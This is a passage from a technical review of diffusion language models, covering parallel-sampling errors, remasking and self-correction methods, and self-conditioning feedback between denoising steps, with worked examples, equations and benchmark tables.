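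A sampler that fills one token per step always gets the city right here, because each pass conditions on the tokens already drawn. If it draws "New" first, the next pass gives "York" a probability of 1. If it draws "Angeles" first, the next pass gives "Los" a probability of 1. Without conditioning on its own output, the model gets the city wrong half the time.

More training does not help, since the network's predictions were already perfect. In *Energy-Based Diffusion Language Models for Text Generation*, Xu, Geffner and colleagues (2024) argue that a network that predicts each token separately can never match the exact distribution of whole texts, however good it is. In their method, the diffusion model generates several drafts in parallel, and a second model, which can be autoregressive, scores each complete draft. The sampler then picks one with a probability that depends on its score.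 An autoregressive scorer would give "New Angeles" a probability of zero, ruling it out. The method made generation up to 1.3 times faster at the same quality, but it does not avoid self-conditioning, because the scoring model has to process the diffusion model's output.

Ben-Hamu and colleagues split the total error of a masked sampler into two parts. Let q be the true distribution, p the sampler's, U_s the positions filled in step s and v_s the text visible before that step. With D for the measure of error just described,

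$$D(q\,\|\,p)\le\sum_s\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_{i\in U_s}D\big(q(x^i\mid v_s)\,\|\,p_\theta(x^i\mid v_s)\big)+D\big(q(x^{U_s}\mid v_s)\,\|\,\textstyle\prod_{i\in U_s}q(x^i\mid v_s)\big)\Big].$$

The inner sum is the model error, which measures how far the network's predictions are from the true conditional probabilities and is zero if the network is perfect. The last term is the parallel-sampling error, which is zero if each step fills only one position. The formula has no separate term for feeding samples back into the network.

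But the formula averages over partial texts from the true distribution. If a sampler has already written "New Angeles", no true probability exists for the next word, because real texts never begin that way. A parallel-sampling error in one step therefore leaves the network with a context for which its training provided no correct answer. Fomenko, Kryzhanovskiy and colleagues (2026) describe this in *NAVIRA* as the typical failure of masked models, in which tokens from the same step conflict and later steps use them as context.

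### What the entropy rule allows

DiffusionGemma's entropy rule comes from Ben-Hamu and colleagues, who designed it to limit this error. Its budget of 0.1 nats (about 0.14 bits) limits the total entropy of the kept tokens, excluding the least certain one.

In the city example, each token has an entropy of 0.693 nats, so keeping both would use 0.693 nats, which exceeds the budget of 0.1. The sampler therefore keeps one word, say "New", and predicts the other again in the next pass with "New" in the input. The rule is meant to speed up parallel writing, but it makes the sampler write these tokens one at a time because they depend on each other.

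The rule can still accept tokens that depend on each other in the same step. Suppose "New York" has a probability of 98 per cent and "Los Angeles" 2 per cent. Each token then has an entropy of 0.098 nats, so, ignoring temperature, the sampler keeps both at once. The probability of getting "New Angeles" or "Los York" is 2 × 0.98 × 0.02, or about 4 per cent.

The rule can also be stricter than necessary. In a story, a character might be called Anna or Maria and drive a red or a blue car, with even odds for each and no connection between the two. Drawing the name and the colour together would cause no error, but the rule prevents this because each has an entropy of 0.693 nats. A single pass returns only marginal distributions, which look the same here as in the city example, so the sampler can't distinguish the two cases. The marginals show only that a token with almost no uncertainty can't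 depend much on anything else.

So the text already determines most of the tokens that the rule accepts together. Code and mathematics contain many such tokens. With LLaDA and Dream, the rule made generation two to three times faster than filling one token per step, without lowering scores on standard tests in either subject.

### How many steps a text needs

A longer invented text, with 128 city names in a row (256 tokens), shows how the error grows. Each city is independently "New York" or "Los Angeles". A perfect network fills the masks in random order, the same number in each step. It can get a city wrong only if it fills both of the city's tokens in the same step, and then it does so half the time.

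| Length of text | Steps | Share of cities that go wrong | Chance that all cities are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 32 | 1.4% | about 17% |
| 512 tokens | 32 | 1.5% | about 2% |
| 512 tokens | 64 | 0.7% | about 17% |

The share of wrong cities hardly changes when the text is twice as long, but the chance that the whole text has no errors falls sharply. The sampler has to run twice as many steps to restore that chance.

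Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*, proved a general version of this contrast for masked diffusion. Measured by perplexity, which averages over tokens, a masked model can come close to the best possible result in a number of steps that doesn't depend on the length of the text. If the whole sequence has to be correct, the number of steps must grow in proportion to the length, and the speed advantage over autoregressive models disappears. The appropriate measure depends on the task, since one wrong step can ruin a proof or a program, while a reader may forgive an odd word in a long letter.

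*Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* (2025) bounds the sampling error for masked models. With T steps, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The constant in front is the total mutual information, which is the sum over all tokens of how much information the rest of the text gives about each one. For the text with 128 cities it is 256 bits, 1 for each token, because each half of a name determines the other half. If the network is imperfect, more steps cannot reduce the error below the level set by its training error.

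Writing several characters at once can raise a model's loss by a moderate amount. When Hoogeboom and colleagues let their model write 250 characters in 20 steps instead of 250, its loss rose from 1.43 to 1.51 bits per character. Over the whole passage, the increase adds up to 20 bits, as much as is lost by choosing the two halves of 20 city names independently.

Not every text needs many steps. A sampler designed around the structure of the city names could write all 128 of them in two steps without error, by drawing the first word of every name and then the second, because the first words are independent of one another and determine the second words. The entropy rule doesn't use this structure. It would take 129 steps for the same text, because each step after the first could keep only the missing half of one city and one half of the next. Choosing which tokens to accept together can therefore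 save a sampler many steps.

### Choosing tokens that can go together

Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SetCommit*, propose a way of making this choice without retraining the model. They noticed that the most confident predictions are often next to each other, but neighbouring tokens also influence one another most. When the team revealed one prediction, the probability of a predicted token beside it changed by 0.115 on average, compared with 0.035 for one 32 positions away.

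One experiment tested whether the grouping itself matters. It took partly written answers to school mathematics problems and accepted the same number of tokens in each, using different selection rules. Every run then continued in the same way with the same number of steps left. Spreading out the accepted tokens raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 percentage points over taking the usual confident clusters. The gain was 10.4 points when the model had written an eighth of the answer, zero at the halfway point and 3.3 points at three quarters. The early gain is probably larger because few tokens are visible at that stage, which leaves more text for a bad combination to influence.

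SetCommit scores each candidate token for reliability and subtracts a penalty if it is close to another uncertain token that the sampler has already chosen. In the paper's example, "The plants ___ because they received no water for several weeks", the model first predicts "grew" for the gap, with a probability of 0.71. An ordinary sampler that keeps the four most probable words accepts "grew" together with "plants", "because" and "water". SetCommit leaves the gap open and accepts "no" instead, despite its slightly lower probability of 0.68. In the next pass, with "no water" in view, the model gives "died" a probability of 0.99. The figures are invented, but they illustrate the method's purpose, which is to delay a token until the model can read the words on which that token depends.

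In tests with LLaDA and Dream on mathematics and programming, SetCommit raised scores by 4.9 to 7.4 points when the models had 32 passes per answer. SetCommit needed 48 passes to come within 3 points of a 128-pass run, while the standard samplers needed 64 to 96. The method also remasks some earlier tokens, so better grouping doesn't account for all of the improvement. Distance between tokens is only a rough guide to whether they depend on each other, since a variable name in a program can depend on a line far above it and two neighbouring words may be unrelated.

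### Nearly one token at a time

The theorem about writing orders doesn't cover DiffusionGemma, which uses uniform diffusion, but in practice the model can come close to the behavior it describes. After the first stage of training, the model's scores kept improving as the developers raised the maximum number of denoising steps to 192 for a canvas of 256 tokens. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* calls denoising at that setting "roughly any-order autoregressive".

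The finished model gains little from more than 48 steps. The second stage of training raised its output from about 5 tokens per pass to nearly 20, while its average score in science and programming rose by 10 points. This is consistent with the theory, because the training also lowered the entropy of the model's predictions. Tokens that are almost certain can't depend much on each other, so the sampler can draw them at the same time.

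In the city example, a model that always answers "New York" can write both words in one step without ever producing "New Angeles", but it also never produces "Los Angeles". Such certainty is useful for a mathematics problem with one correct answer, as long as the model's answer is right. The lost variety matters more when a user asks for ten different opening lines for a story.

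## Do early mistakes mislead later steps, and can the model take them back?

If a sampler writes "New Angeles", every later step has the wrong name in its input. Autoregressive models have the same problem, and researchers were debating how much it matters long before diffusion models could write usable text.

### Exposure bias in autoregressive models

In 2015, Samy Bengio and colleagues tried to narrow the mismatch between training and inference in autoregressive models with a method called scheduled sampling. During training, they replaced some of the correct earlier tokens with the model's own guesses, increasing the share as training went on. Soon afterwards, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues named the problem exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to real text. To address it, they had the model write whole passages during training and rewarded it for good ones.

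The usual worry was that a small mistake would lead the model into unfamiliar text, where it would make a larger one. Tianxing He and colleagues tested this in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2021) by having language models continue both real openings and openings that the models had written. Continuations of real openings were somewhat better, but the difference was limited and did not keep growing as the text got longer. The team concluded that the models could recover from a bad opening.

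A text can become fluent again, however, and still build on a false statement. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Muru Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether a given number is prime. The models usually answered yes or no before explaining. When the answer was wrong, the explanation often contained another false claim, such as an incorrect factorisation. Yet when shown these claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 87%.

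Not every model is misled in this way, as the Qwen3 reasoning models showed in the running-total experiments of Sinha and colleagues.

### Plausible errors mislead more than random ones

Diffusion models have a form of exposure bias, because their mistakes look quite different from the masks and random tokens used in training.

Yao (2026), in *Targeted Remasking*, compared several kinds of context using LLaDA 2.1-mini, a masked diffusion model with 16 billion parameters. Yao varied the first gap in the sentence "I went to ___ and visited the ___ Tower" and read the model's prediction for the second.

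| First gap | Prediction for the second gap | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| France | Eiffel | 0.97 |
| a mask | Eiffel | 0.82 |
| banana | Eiffel | 0.33 |
| Japan | Tokyo | 0.91 |

If the sentence was supposed to be about France, "Japan" makes the model confident in the wrong tower, while "banana" only makes it less certain, without pointing it to any particular wrong answer. A plausible error therefore does much more harm than a random one, and a mask does less harm than either.

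The model infers "Tokyo" from "Japan", which is reasonable because there is a Tokyo Tower in Japan. But "Japan" is wrong, and on the next pass "Tokyo" makes it look right. Yao points out that errors can reinforce each other in this way until the run settles on a stable but incorrect text. We can't tell from one sentence how often this happens, but the example does show why training on random tokens is poor preparation. LLaDA 2.1's training included random wrong tokens, and the model still followed "Japan".

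The repetition loops that the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes probably have a similar cause. Each copy of a word makes the model more likely to predict the same word at nearby positions, and the model's growing certainty then makes the sampler stop early.

Continuous diffusion has the same gap, although its errors are vectors instead of words. In training, the network receives noisy vectors calculated from the correct text, but in use it receives vectors from its own previous step. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Can Diffusion Model Achieve Better Performance in Text Generation?*, trained a story-writing model on its own predicted vectors. This worked better than standard training, and a mixture of calculated and predicted vectors worked better still.

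### A second mismatch between blocks

Many diffusion models write long answers block by block, which creates another difference between training and use. Standard fine-tuning hides random tokens throughout an answer, so the model learns to fill gaps when some earlier text is missing and some later text is visible. When it writes block by block, the earlier blocks are complete and the later ones do not exist yet.

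In *Blockwise SFT for Diffusion Language Models*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2025) calculated how rarely random masking in training leaves all earlier tokens visible, as they are when the model generates block by block. If training masks 30% of the tokens, the chance that 100 earlier tokens are all visible is 0.7¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 quadrillion. Their method picks one block per training example, leaves everything before it visible, hides everything after it and computes the loss only inside the block.

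They fine-tuned LLaDA 8B both ways with the same amount of computation. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the model scored 62.1% before fine-tuning, 67.7% after the standard method and 76.0% after the blockwise method. On the harder MATH problems, the standard method lowered the score from 31.7% to 29.6%, while the blockwise method raised it to 34.2%.

This doesn't remove exposure bias, because in use the earlier blocks are still the model's own work and may be wrong.

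Block size also matters. Jain (2026), in *Adaptive Block Diffusion*, found that models trained with one block size had their lowest perplexity near that size and sharply higher perplexity at others. Training a single model on block sizes from 1 to 128 tokens removed these sharp increases.

A block boundary can also fall in a bad place, such as the middle of a number, and the model then has to freeze the first digits before it has settled the last. Wang, Qiu and Huang (2026), in *When to Commit?*, choose the boundary by testing how much the tokens before it depend on those after it. The model predicts the earlier tokens twice, with the later ones visible and with them hidden. If S is the average difference between the two predictions per token, the sampler picks the block length n that maximises

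$$\log n - nS.$$

If S were 0.05 at every possible boundary, the best block length would be 20 tokens. At 0.01, it would be 100 tokens, if the maximum block size allowed it. So blocks are shorter where the text depends heavily on what follows.

The true later tokens are not yet known, so the method uses the model's draft of them. A block with errors could pass this test if the draft that follows contains the same misunderstanding.

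### Why plain masked diffusion freezes its tokens

Masked diffusion learns to reverse a corruption process that turns tokens into masks and never turns a mask back into a token. If a token is still visible in a heavily damaged text, it must also have been visible in every less damaged version. The exact reversal therefore copies visible tokens unchanged. When the noise level drops from t to s, each mask stays a mask with probability s/t and otherwise becomes a token:

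$$P(\text{token at } s\mid\text{mask at } t)=\frac{t-s}{t},\qquad P(\text{same token at } s\mid\text{token at } t)=1.$$

Going from t = 0.5 to s = 0.4 fills a fifth of the masks on average and changes nothing else. Tokens that are already filled in stay fixed during generation, so the model can't correct its mistakes.

A model that revises its text needs a sampler that can replace visible tokens and some way to tell which tokens are wrong. *Guided Star-Shaped Masked Diffusion* (Meshchaninov, Shibaev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the training loss covers only masked positions, so nothing trains the network to judge the tokens it can see. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (Schiff, Belhasin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correction procedure failed to correct the errors when applied to a model with standard training.

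### Random remasking

At each step, ReMDM, a sampler from 2025, turns some randomly chosen tokens back into masks, and the model then predicts them again. The new predictions may be better because more of the text is visible by then. ReMDM works with existing models without further training.

Remasking tokens at random is inefficient. If 10 tokens out of 100 are wrong and the sampler remasks 10 at random, it removes one wrong token and nine correct ones on average. The sampler needs many steps to reach most of the errors, and each step risks adding new ones. When Schiff and colleagues added ReMDM to a fine-tuned LLaDA, scores on four mathematics and programming tests fell by 0.4 to 6.9 points. Other settings did better, but still much worse than training the model to correct itself.

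The timing of the remasking also matters. Meshchaninov and colleagues tested a sampler mathematically equivalent to one setting of ReMDM. At each step, the model predicts the entire text, and the sampler masks a random part of that draft, regardless of which tokens were visible before. When they used this sampler for the whole run, the text became incoherent. The model predicted the early drafts from very few visible tokens, so their words didn't fit together, and the random masking could keep the bad words while deleting the better ones the model had relied on.

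The best results came from running the ordinary sampler for the first 60 to 80% of the process and the remasking sampler for the rest. Taking back a token is therefore of little use at the start, when the model has nothing better to replace it with.

### Learning to find the errors

Other methods train a detector to pick out tokens that may need revising. Huang, Wang and colleagues (*Don't Settle Too Early*, 2025) gave LLaDA a second set of layers that produces a confidence score for every position. In training, they masked part of each text and replaced up to a tenth of the remaining tokens with random ones. The added layers learned to give correct tokens a high score and random ones a low score. For a mask, the target score was the probability the model assigned to the correct token.

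At each step, the RemeDi sampler keeps the highest-scoring tokens, whether new or old, and masks the rest. In one example, the model first wrote "left for the pies", then remasked "left" and replaced it with "used". Compared with standard fine-tuning on the same data, RemeDi's training raised accuracy from 40.1 to 42.7% on a set of 500 MATH problems and from 48.2 to 50.0% on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. On GSM8K, the gain was only half a point. Reinforcement learning then raised RemeDi's results further by rewarding whole runs that ended in a correct answer.

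RemeDi remasked about 9 tokens per block of 32 on the easiest MATH problems and nearly 14 on the hardest. Its accuracy fell from 86% to 19% over the same range. Frequent revision was a sign of difficulty, and it often didn't lead to the right answer.

A detector trained on random tokens mostly learns to spot obvious errors, such as a stray "banana". Meshchaninov and colleagues instead trained theirs on the model's own mistakes. They masked part of a real text, had the model fill the gaps, and marked each position where the result differed from the original. The detector learned to predict these marks from the filled-in text. The team deliberately withheld which tokens the model had filled in and how confident the model had been. Unmasked tokens were always correct in training, so a detector with this information could simply learn to label every unmasked token as correct.

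The marks are imperfect, because a draft that has "large" where the original has "big" counts as wrong. Even so, a small language model using the detector wrote more fluent and more varied text in 128 steps than samplers with other remasking rules did in 512. It took 3.4 seconds per text, compared with 9.2 for random remasking.

The team then added a detector to Dream 7B and used a tenth of the model's denoising steps for corrections. Scores rose on all seven tests, but most gains were modest, such as 2.9 points on instruction following, 1.8 on graduate-level science questions and 0.1 on GSM8K.

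PRISM, another detector from 2025, estimates for each token y_i in a draft y the probability that it is correct given all the other tokens:

$$g_i(y)=P(x_i=y_i\mid y\text{ with position }i\text{ masked}).$$

PRISM can therefore give "Japan" a low score if the rest of the text is about France. But Fomenko and colleagues noticed a flaw in how its sampler uses the score. The sampler finds bad tokens and predicts new ones in the same pass through the network, so the new predictions still depend on the tokens it is about to remove. For example, it predicts the name of the tower while "Japan" is still in the input.

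The NAVIRA sampler removes the bad tokens, then runs the network again. In tests with a small model of 170 million parameters, it produced more fluent text than PRISM for the same total number of passes.

They also found that always removing the lowest-scoring tokens gradually makes the text repetitive. A low score can mean that a word is wrong or just that it is rare, so a strict rule keeps deleting correct but rare words. NAVIRA therefore chooses which tokens to remove at random, favoring those with low scores. This preserves variety but makes the text somewhat less fluent, so the team keeps the randomness low at first and raises it towards the end of the run.

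Detectors did better than simple rules based on the model's uncertainty. Text became repetitive much sooner with those rules. Meshchaninov and colleagues found that remasking tokens based on the model's confidence worked less well than remasking them at random, which makes sense if the model's training never covered its confidence in visible tokens.

### Replacing a token or masking it again

LLaDA 2.1, released in 2026, can replace one visible token directly with another when the network gives the new token a probability above 0.5. Yao argues that the model should instead turn a doubtful token back into a mask and wait.

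One reason is that a word can be clearly wrong without having an obvious replacement. In "He felt very purple", LLaDA 2.1-mini gave "purple" a probability of 0.00002, but the best alternatives, "sad" and "happy", had only 0.12 and 0.11, so the editing rule left "purple" in place. Yao's main rule depends only on the current token's probability. It remasks tokens that fall below 0.3, at most once per position and at most a quarter of the positions per step.

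The other reason is that the model may replace a token too early. In a reading test where the correct answer was 857, the model had written the 8 but not yet the other two digits. The editing rule changed the 8 to a 6, which then had a probability of 0.64, and the final answer was 657. Remasking also removed the 8, but once the 5 and the 7 were there, the model gave the 8 a probability of 0.94 and wrote it again.

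Yao compared the two rules on 12 tests, using the same model with no extra training. Remasking raised accuracy from 82.3% to 88.3% on CMATH, which has 1,098 Chinese primary-school math problems. Scores rose 1.1 points on instruction following and fell 3 points on a programming test. Scores on the other tests, including two more in mathematics, changed by less than half a point.

The large gain on CMATH came from repairing garbled final answers. In 155 of the model's 194 wrong answers, the working contained the right result but the final answer was garbled, with 18 becoming 188, for example, or 32 becoming 2. Remasking repaired 92 of these 155. Yao had also chosen the settings on a sample of 100 CMATH problems, which probably favoured that test. On this sample, the best setting remasked 69 tokens in an average answer of 334 and got 93% right. Settings that remasked more than a thousand times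 per answer stayed below 88%, still above the 81% for direct editing.

### Mixing masks with random tokens

LLaDA 2.1's ability to edit comes from mixing random tokens into its training, an idea that GIDD introduced in smaller models in 2025. With a mixed corruption process, a position holds

- a mask with probability 1 − γ,
- the original token with probability γρ, or
- a random token with probability γ(1 − ρ),

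apart from the small chance that the random token happens to be the original one. If γ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.8, half the tokens are masks, 40% are original and 10% are random. Both numbers fall as the noise increases. The network has to fill the masks and also find the visible tokens that don't belong.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a variant called SCDD in *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction*. SCDD always changes a token directly, while GIDD sometimes takes two steps, turning the token back into a mask before correcting it. The team compared several models about the size of the smallest GPT-2 by measuring the perplexity of their texts under a larger GPT-2.

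| Model | 32 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Masks only | 169.9 | 88.5 |
| Masks only, with ReMDM | 166.3 | 68.3 |
| GIDD | 82.1 | 63.8 |
| SCDD | 74.5 | 55.7 |

Random remasking hardly helps in 32 steps, while the models trained to correct tokens halve the perplexity. The timing of the corrections depends on the training. SCDD made nearly 40% of its corrections in the first 200 of 512 steps when the share of random tokens in training was highest in heavily damaged texts, but made most of them in the last 100 steps when that share was highest in lightly damaged texts.

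To check that these changes were improvements, the team replaced 5 to 50 tokens in human-written passages with random ones and ran a single denoising step. SCDD changed almost all of the damaged tokens and restored 64 to 69% of them exactly. With 50 damaged tokens, perplexity fell from 154.8 to 25.5, but with only 5, it rose from 22.0 to 23.8. The step seems to do a little harm of its own, which outweighs the benefit when there is little to repair.

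The test also used random errors, which are easy to correct. In one of SCDD's texts, the model changed the meaningless "haveulhu" to "have received" between two steps, but it left a sentence about a football club's "seventh deaf head coach". That phrase is grammatical and each word fits its neighbours, so it doesn't look like random noise.

Learning to correct tokens also makes the basic task harder. On real text, the model trained only on masks had a perplexity of 24.7, while the two versions of SCDD had 28.4 and 32.5. The masks-only model did better than the mixed models on five of seven common-sense tests.

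### Training on the model's own mistakes

Schiff and colleagues developed ProSeCo, which trains a model on the kind of errors it will meet in use. They mask part of a real text and have the model fill every gap with its most likely token. Then they give the completed draft back to the same model and train it to restore the original. If x is the original text, z the masked version and y the model's draft, the loss for one text is

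$$w_t\left[\sum_{i\in M}-\log p_\theta(x_i\mid z)+\sum_{i=1}^{L}-\log p_\theta(x_i\mid y)\right],$$

where M is the set of masked positions and w_t the usual weight for the noise level. The first sum is the ordinary masked diffusion loss. The second covers the whole text, so the model has to correct its mistakes and leave the right tokens alone.

This is close to scheduled sampling, but it suits diffusion models better because a masked model can produce a complete draft in one pass, while an autoregressive model needs one pass per token. During generation, ProSeCo alternates between filling masks and correcting the whole draft.

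The team fine-tuned LLaDA 8B on the same data in several ways. MBPP is another set of short programming tasks.

| Training and sampling | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks only | 58.5 | 56.9 | 88.9 | 46.6 |
| Masks only, with ReMDM | 56.1 | 50.0 | 88.5 | 46.2 |
| Masks and random tokens | 64.0 | 56.9 | 89.0 | 48.5 |
| ProSeCo, no correction steps | 69.5 | 57.4 | 91.4 | 52.0 |
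| ProSeCo, with correction steps | 72.6 | 69.3 | 92.2 | 55.1 |

Training on the model's own errors gives better results than training on random ones in every column. ProSeCo needs two passes per training example, but a model trained only on masks for twice as many steps didn't match it.

On three of the four tests, most of the gain comes from the new training, before the model revises anything. On HumanEval, for example, the training adds 11 points and the correction steps add 3. On the fourth test, MBPP, most of the gain comes from revision. Schiff and colleagues suggest that a model trained on flawed drafts may be less easily misled by them, though the extra loss may also simply improve training in general.

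The correction steps also let the model write faster. ProSeCo could fill 4 to 8 tokens per step, correct the draft at every second step, and still beat a masks-only model that filled one token at a time. It used a quarter to a half as many passes.

A two-step loss is a simpler way to use the model's own output. During training, the model takes two denoising steps and gradually relies more on its earlier prediction. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, a model trained this way scored 70.8% on GSM8K, compared with 67.7% for standard fine-tuning and 76.0% for their blockwise method.

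### Do errors build up less than in autoregressive models?

Schiff and colleagues collected results, some from earlier papers, for small models trained on the same web texts. The table below gives MAUVE scores, which measure how closely a collection of generated texts resembles real ones on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | 128 passes | 256 passes | 512 passes | 1,024 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
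| Masked diffusion, no revision | 0.015 | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.042 |
| With ReMDM | 0.057 | 0.216 | 0.350 | 0.403 |
| With PRISM | 0.118 | 0.294 | 0.423 | 0.527 |
| ProSeCo | 0.295 | 0.557 | 0.597 | 0.604 |
| Autoregressive | – | – | – | 0.76 |

Revision closes much of the gap, but the autoregressive model, which can't revise any tokens, still does best. It uses 1,024 passes to generate 1,024 tokens, no more than the diffusion models in the last column use.

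The comparison doesn't isolate the build-up of errors. Masked models also have to learn many more kinds of prediction, which could explain part of the difference. Perplexity on real text doesn't isolate it either, because the input contains no mistakes to build on. A direct test would plant the same wrong statements in the unfinished texts of two matched models and measure how much accuracy each loses, as Sinha and colleagues did for autoregressive models.

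### A revision depends on the draft it revises

In all of these methods, the model corrects its text by reading that same text, so a misleading draft could lead to a misleading correction. Revision is a form of self-conditioning, so there seems little reason to expect it to fix the problems that self-conditioning causes.

The example of the two cities shows that it can. Filling both words in one step gives the two real cities and the two nonsense names a probability of 0.25 each. Now suppose the sampler remasks one of the two words at random and predicts it again while reading the other. The real cities stay as they are. "New Angeles" becomes "Los Angeles" if the first word goes and "New York" if the second one does. The same happens to "Los York", so each real city ends up with

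$$0.25+\tfrac12\times0.25+\tfrac12\times0.25=0.5,$$

which is its true probability. One revision, based on a draft that was wrong half the time, has removed the whole parallel-sampling error. Statisticians know this procedure as Gibbs sampling. If the network's probabilities are exact, redrawing one token at a time never takes the results further from the true distribution. Remasking both words and filling them together, on the other hand, would bring back the original error.

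Real networks also damage some correct tokens. Suppose a revision repairs a share r of the wrong tokens and spoils a share b of the right ones. An error rate of e then becomes

$$e'=(1-r)\,e+b\,(1-e).$$

With r = 0.6 and b = 0.02, an error rate of 10% falls to 5.8% after one revision and 4.2% after two. Further revisions can't bring it below b / (b + r), about 3.2%, and a draft that starts with fewer errors than this gets worse. This fits the SCDD experiment, where perplexity ended up between 23.8 and 25.5 however many tokens the team damaged.

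The formula assumes that every error is equally easy to repair, but errors that support one another are harder to fix. If the draft wrongly contains both "Japan" and "Tokyo", remasking only the second word will most likely bring "Tokyo" back. To correct them, the model must remask both words at once or have other text that contradicts them, such as a prompt about a holiday in Paris.

In Yao's CMATH results, most of the answers that remasking repaired were ones where the working already contained the correct result, which contradicted the final answer. Where the reasoning itself was wrong, the text contained no such contradiction, and remasking only reduced the number of errors from 39 to 38.

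## What does the model pass to itself between denoising steps?

Between steps, a diffusion model's draft holds either one token or a mask at each position. The previous step produced a probability for every token in the vocabulary, but a basic masked sampler discards nearly all of these numbers. If the network gives "mouse" a probability of 0.45 and "cat" 0.4, and the sampler leaves the position masked, the next step receives only the mask, without either probability.

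The self-conditioning input, which carries the previous predictions forward as vectors, avoids this loss.

### From Analog Bits to DiffusionGemma

Chen, Zhang and Hinton (2022), in *Analog Bits*, introduced the feature for a continuous diffusion model that generated images and captions. An ordinary denoising network estimates the finished data from the current noisy version alone. Theirs also receives the estimate it made one step earlier:

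$$\hat{x}^{\text{new}}=f(x_t,\ \hat{x}^{\text{old}},\ t).$$

Feeding the old estimate back in takes almost no extra computation during generation, since the estimate already exists. Training examples have no previous step, however, because each one is a text or image at a single random noise level. Chen and colleagues therefore set the extra input to zeros for about half the examples, which also prepares the network for the first step of a run. For the other half, the network runs twice on the same noisy example, first with zeros and then with its own first estimate, and only the second result counts towards the loss.

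Training does not backpropagate through the first estimate, which keeps the added training time below 25%. In *Simple Self-Conditioning Adaptation for Masked Diffusion Models*, Cardei, Ta and Fioretto (2026) argue that backpropagating through it could also let the network lower its loss by shaping the first output to help the second pass, instead of giving its best estimate of the text.

DiffusionGemma turns its predictions into vectors by averaging. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, describe the calculation, which for position i amounts to

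$$s_i=\sum_{v}p_i(v)\,e(v),\qquad \text{next input}_i=e(x_i)+g(s_i).$$

Here p_i(v) is the probability of token v after the sampler applies its temperature, e(v) is the token's embedding, x_i is the token currently on the canvas, and g is a small network with 7.8 million parameters, about 0.03% of the model's total. In matrix form, s is the softmax of the model's scores, multiplied by the embedding matrix.

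If the embedding of "cat" were (1, 0) and that of "mouse" were (0, 1), a prediction of 0.4 for "cat" and 0.6 for "mouse" would become the vector (0.4, 0.6). The program calculates this vector from the probabilities, so it does not depend on which token the sampler drew. If the sampler had put the random token "violin" at that position, the next pass would receive both "violin" and the vector.

### What a draw throws away

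*Loopholing Discrete Diffusion* (Jo, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) calls the loss of information at each draw the "sampling wall". It compares a position where two tokens have probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 with one where they have 0.20 and 0.80. If the sampler draws the second token both times, the next step can't distinguish the near tie from the clear preference.

This loss would not matter for a perfect masked model that fills positions in random order. Its earlier predictions depended only on tokens that are still visible, so it could recompute them. A real network benefits from its earlier predictions because it can refine a rough estimate instead of starting over. In DiffusionGemma, the vectors can also hold information that exists nowhere else, since the sampler replaces the tokens at uncertain positions with random ones.

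*PreDiff-LM* (2026) describes the input as a soft substitute for the information that masked tokens can't get about one another. Without this input, the model's perplexity on text with half the tokens masked rose from 69 to 214. But the substitute is incomplete. In the example of the two cities, the vectors would carry all four words at 0.5 each, without recording which ones belong together.

Jo and colleagues' method, Loopholing, passes on the network's last internal vector instead of an average of word embeddings. With 1,024 steps, it lowered the perplexity of generated text, as measured by another model, from 109 to 49 for a masked model and from 74 to 29 for a uniform one. It also helped with arithmetic puzzles, which can be scored without another model. In the Game of 24, where the task is to combine given numbers into a formula that equals 24, it raised the accuracy of a model with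 85 million parameters from 47% to 63%.

In another experiment, they periodically replaced the carried vector with a fresh one computed from the current canvas. Text quality improved when they waited longer between replacements, so the vector had accumulated useful information over many steps. Jo and colleagues compare this setup to a recurrent neural network, an older design that carries a hidden state forward while also taking its own last output as input.

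Cardei and colleagues added the feature to an already trained masked model, using about 1% as many tokens as the original training. The table gives the perplexity of the generated texts under GPT-2 Large.

| Training with the previous prediction | 1 step | 128 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4,169 | 87.6 | 42.9 |
| Half the time | 4,194 | 71.8 | 37.0 |
| Always | 4,060 | 44.6 | 23.7 |

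With a single step there is no previous prediction, and the three versions perform about equally badly. With more steps, the usual method of training with feedback half the time does much worse than training with constant feedback. Cardei and colleagues explain that a finished model can already predict without the extra input, so further training without it leaves less time for learning to use it.

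Other measures show smaller gains. Perplexity on real text fell from 23.7 to 23.1, and the average quality score from a language model judge rose from 33.1 to 36.5 out of 100. When the team generated small molecules, more were chemically valid (618 of 1,024, up from 594) but fewer were new (180, down from 207), so the feedback seems to have made that model more conservative.

Nobody fully understands why the feature helps text so much more than images and sound. In *Continuous diffusion language models*, Dieleman notes that the feature breaks many samplers' assumption that the next step depends only on the current canvas. He mentions one explanation, by Yoo and colleagues, that the feedback approximates an inner loop in which the model's prediction is fed back until it stops changing. A prediction that has stopped changing can still be wrong.

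### When the feedback does harm

Self-conditioning creates its own training-inference mismatch. In training, the network computes the first estimate from the same noisy text that it receives in the second pass. At inference, the estimate comes from the previous step, and the sampler has already moved the text towards it. The network therefore receives the same prediction twice, in the text and as the extra input.

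Li and Xu (2026), in *Improving Few-Step Language Flows with Untied Self-Conditioning*, use a simple statistical model to show why this matters. Two noisy measurements of the same quantity are more useful if their errors are independent. If the quantity has a standard deviation of 1 and the two errors have standard deviations of 1 and 2, the best estimate gives the second measurement a weight of 0.11 when the errors are independent. The best weight falls to zero when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to −0.19 when the correlation is 0.8. In both correlated cases, a network that learned a positive weight in training would be more accurate if it ignored the second measurement.

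They found the same pattern in a continuous language model. They varied only the correlation between the text and the fed-back prediction, leaving the quality of each unchanged. In a run of eight steps, full feedback reduced the squared error by 8% when the two were uncorrelated and increased it by 7% when they were fully correlated. The problem is worst in short runs, because each step is larger and moves the text further towards the last prediction.

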